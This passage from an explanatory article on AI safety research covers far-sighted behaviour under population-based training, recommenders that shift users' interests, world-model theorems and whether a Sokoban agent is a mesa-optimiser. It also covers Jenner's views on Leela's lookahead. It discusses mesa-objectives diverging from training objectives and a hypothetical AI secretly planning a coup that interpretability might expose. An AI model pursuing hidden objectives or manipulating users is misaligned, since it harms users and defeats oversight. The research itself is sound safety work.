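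A remedy called context swapping rotates learners through copies of the environment, so that if one learner cooperates, the next to occupy that copy gets the benefit. In both tests, it reduced far-sighted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, though small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It did not work in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, where showing an article always increased the user's interest in that type, and users grew more or less loyal depending on how much they liked what they saw. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions improve faster, but users' interests also changed faster and further. This greater shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, and below that level population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. A learner may therefore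 need some skill before it can benefit from changing its users.

Recommendations change users by design in the simulation, so it can't show how often this happens in real services. The learners were also far simpler than Leela. Still, the experiments are more direct evidence about training than the chess results. Short-sighted reward produced short-sighted behaviour by default, but adding a selection process could change the behaviour without changing the reward.

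### World models and one-step goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask whether an agent with one-step goals needs to know how its environment works. They define a world model as the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. Their agents' input includes a goal, which may consist of several subgoals to reach in order.

Their first theorem concerns agents that can handle goals with up to n subgoals, where n is greater than 1. For each goal, the agent must succeed with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. An observer who knows only how the agent acts when given various goals can then estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

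√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The observer gives the agent goals that can be met in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice shows which way is more likely to succeed, and many such choices narrow down the probabilities. For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and P = 0.5, the maximum error is 0.10 with 51 subgoals and about 0.03 with 501.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, a simplified version of this method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely on some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the first theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't observe the whole state.

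The second theorem covers goals that the agent must achieve with its next action. Even if an agent is optimal for every such goal, its choices place no limits on any individual transition probability. They may reveal which action is most likely to reach a state, but not how likely that action is to succeed. An agent can therefore be optimal at one-step goals without learning a world model.

One-step training does not necessarily prevent a network from learning a longer horizon. Leela's policy target also differs from a one-step goal, where the next state determines whether the agent has succeeded. Leela's labels depend on what a search found many moves ahead, so a network that predicts them well may need to know a lot about the consequences of moves.

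Neither theorem applies directly to Leela or the Sokoban agent, because neither network takes goals as input. The theorems also concern what can be inferred from an agent's choices, and Richens and colleagues caution that the theorems do not show whether the agent uses its model to plan. Only experiments on the network's internals can show that, and the work on the Sokoban agent's kernels does so for part of a transition model.

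### The Sokoban agent as a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues also claim that the Sokoban agent is a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced this term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a learned system that is itself an optimiser. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. The bottle cap in their example keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching.

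They call the objective used in training the base objective, and the one a mesa-optimiser uses in its own search the mesa-objective. The two can agree throughout training and diverge later. Suppose an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors, or it might learn to seek red things, and its training scores would be the same. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. (Their term for the objective that an observer would infer from behaviour alone is the behavioural objective, and even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense.)

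In 2024, FAR AI's post called the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimiser, mainly because it solves more levels when given extra time to compute. A commenter asked how the researchers knew that the agent used this time to search, as the definition requires, rather than to compute more complicated features of the board. Later analysis of the weights largely answers that question by tracing how the network extends, erases and chooses between routes.

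The way the agent learned also fits the theory. Hubinger and colleagues expected varied tasks and a memory to favour learned optimisers, and the agent trained on 900,000 levels and had a recurrent memory. They also warned that gradient descent might fail to reach such an algorithm if most of its parts had to be in place before any of them helped. This was no great obstacle here, since Taufeeque and colleagues report that the winner-takes-all mechanism, by which competing directions suppress each other, was in place after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps.

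The objective is harder to identify. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to a Q function, an estimate of the reward that will follow from an action. An accurate estimate would be lower for a longer route because of the step penalty, but the path values don't include that penalty. The researchers describe this difference from the training reward as benign.

A missing step cost is not by itself a reason to reject the label, because the concept allows the two objectives to differ. The agent might have proxy alignment, meaning that it optimises a stand-in for the base objective. Here that would be finding a route that connects quickly, which is usually a short one. It might instead have approximate alignment, meaning that it represents the base objective imperfectly. Both descriptions assume that the agent has an objective of its own.

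That assumption is the weakest part of the case. The network's estimate of its total future reward doesn't seem to determine which route it chooses. The path values do, but they depend partly on how a route grew and contain arbitrary preferences. For example, the weights favour pushing down over pushing right when two routes are otherwise equal, although the reward does not depend on direction. Because short routes usually connect first, the network can favour them without representing length or path cost. In this respect it resembles the bottle cap, since it was training that found a mechanism that usually saves steps.

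The conference slides by Taufeeque and colleagues define a mesa-optimiser more loosely, as an AI that optimises a goal and was itself produced by an optimiser. The Sokoban agent fits this description well. Under the 2019 definition, it meets the search condition in a limited form, but nobody has shown that it explicitly represents an objective, which the definition also requires. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, so the disagreement is partly about words.

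The agent plans for rewards within a level, and its training reward counted those same rewards. Calling it a mesa-optimiser would not show that its objective has a longer horizon. No experiment has tested whether it would give up reward in one level for a benefit in the next.

### Jenner's view of the relevance to AI safety

Hubinger and colleagues also suggested that a plain network trained to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which would make it a mesa-optimiser. Leela's policy network plays well, but so far there is evidence only of lookahead and a limited comparison between moves.

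Jenner considers his team's result "only mildly useful for AI safety". In his view, the usual reasons for concern about learned search apply to a general search procedure with a compact, explicit objective. Such a network would have a "goal slot", and replacing its contents would redirect the whole search towards a different goal. He thinks Leela is unlikely to work this way, although his team didn't specifically check. A chess network could even search using chess-specific rules of thumb, without representing the aim of winning anywhere.

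A commenter on his post saw more potential in the methods. If they worked on AI systems that plan in the real world, people could read off the future actions that justify a system's current ones. They might then discover that it was planning a coup, whether or not it represented an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post had implied, but he gave several reasons why the methods might not carry over:

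- Chess may be unusually favourable to lookahead, and the selected puzzles even more so.
- The rules of chess define every state and action exactly, so researchers know what representations to look for. A network's model of the real world would probably be much messier.
- Stronger engines can tell researchers why a chess move is correct. With a real-world system, they might not have a single example in which they knew the reason for an action.
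- Researchers don't understand Leela well enough. Jenner doesn't think his results could show whether it is "trying" to win or pursuing some other objective that usually leads to winning.

The last reason is closely related to the problem of telling the matching network from the simplifying one. Jenner is reasonably optimistic that researchers could eventually answer the question for Leela with a lot more work.

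Jenner told Filan that the project's effect on existential risk from AI was "probably not that amazing". Filan suggested that it could still help to distinguish kinds of search and lookahead in networks, since they may carry different risks. Jenner agreed in general, but said his team had chosen its definition of lookahead because they could show that Leela met it, not by analysing what would make a system dangerous. He thought similar work on language models would be much harder but probably closer to what matters for safety.
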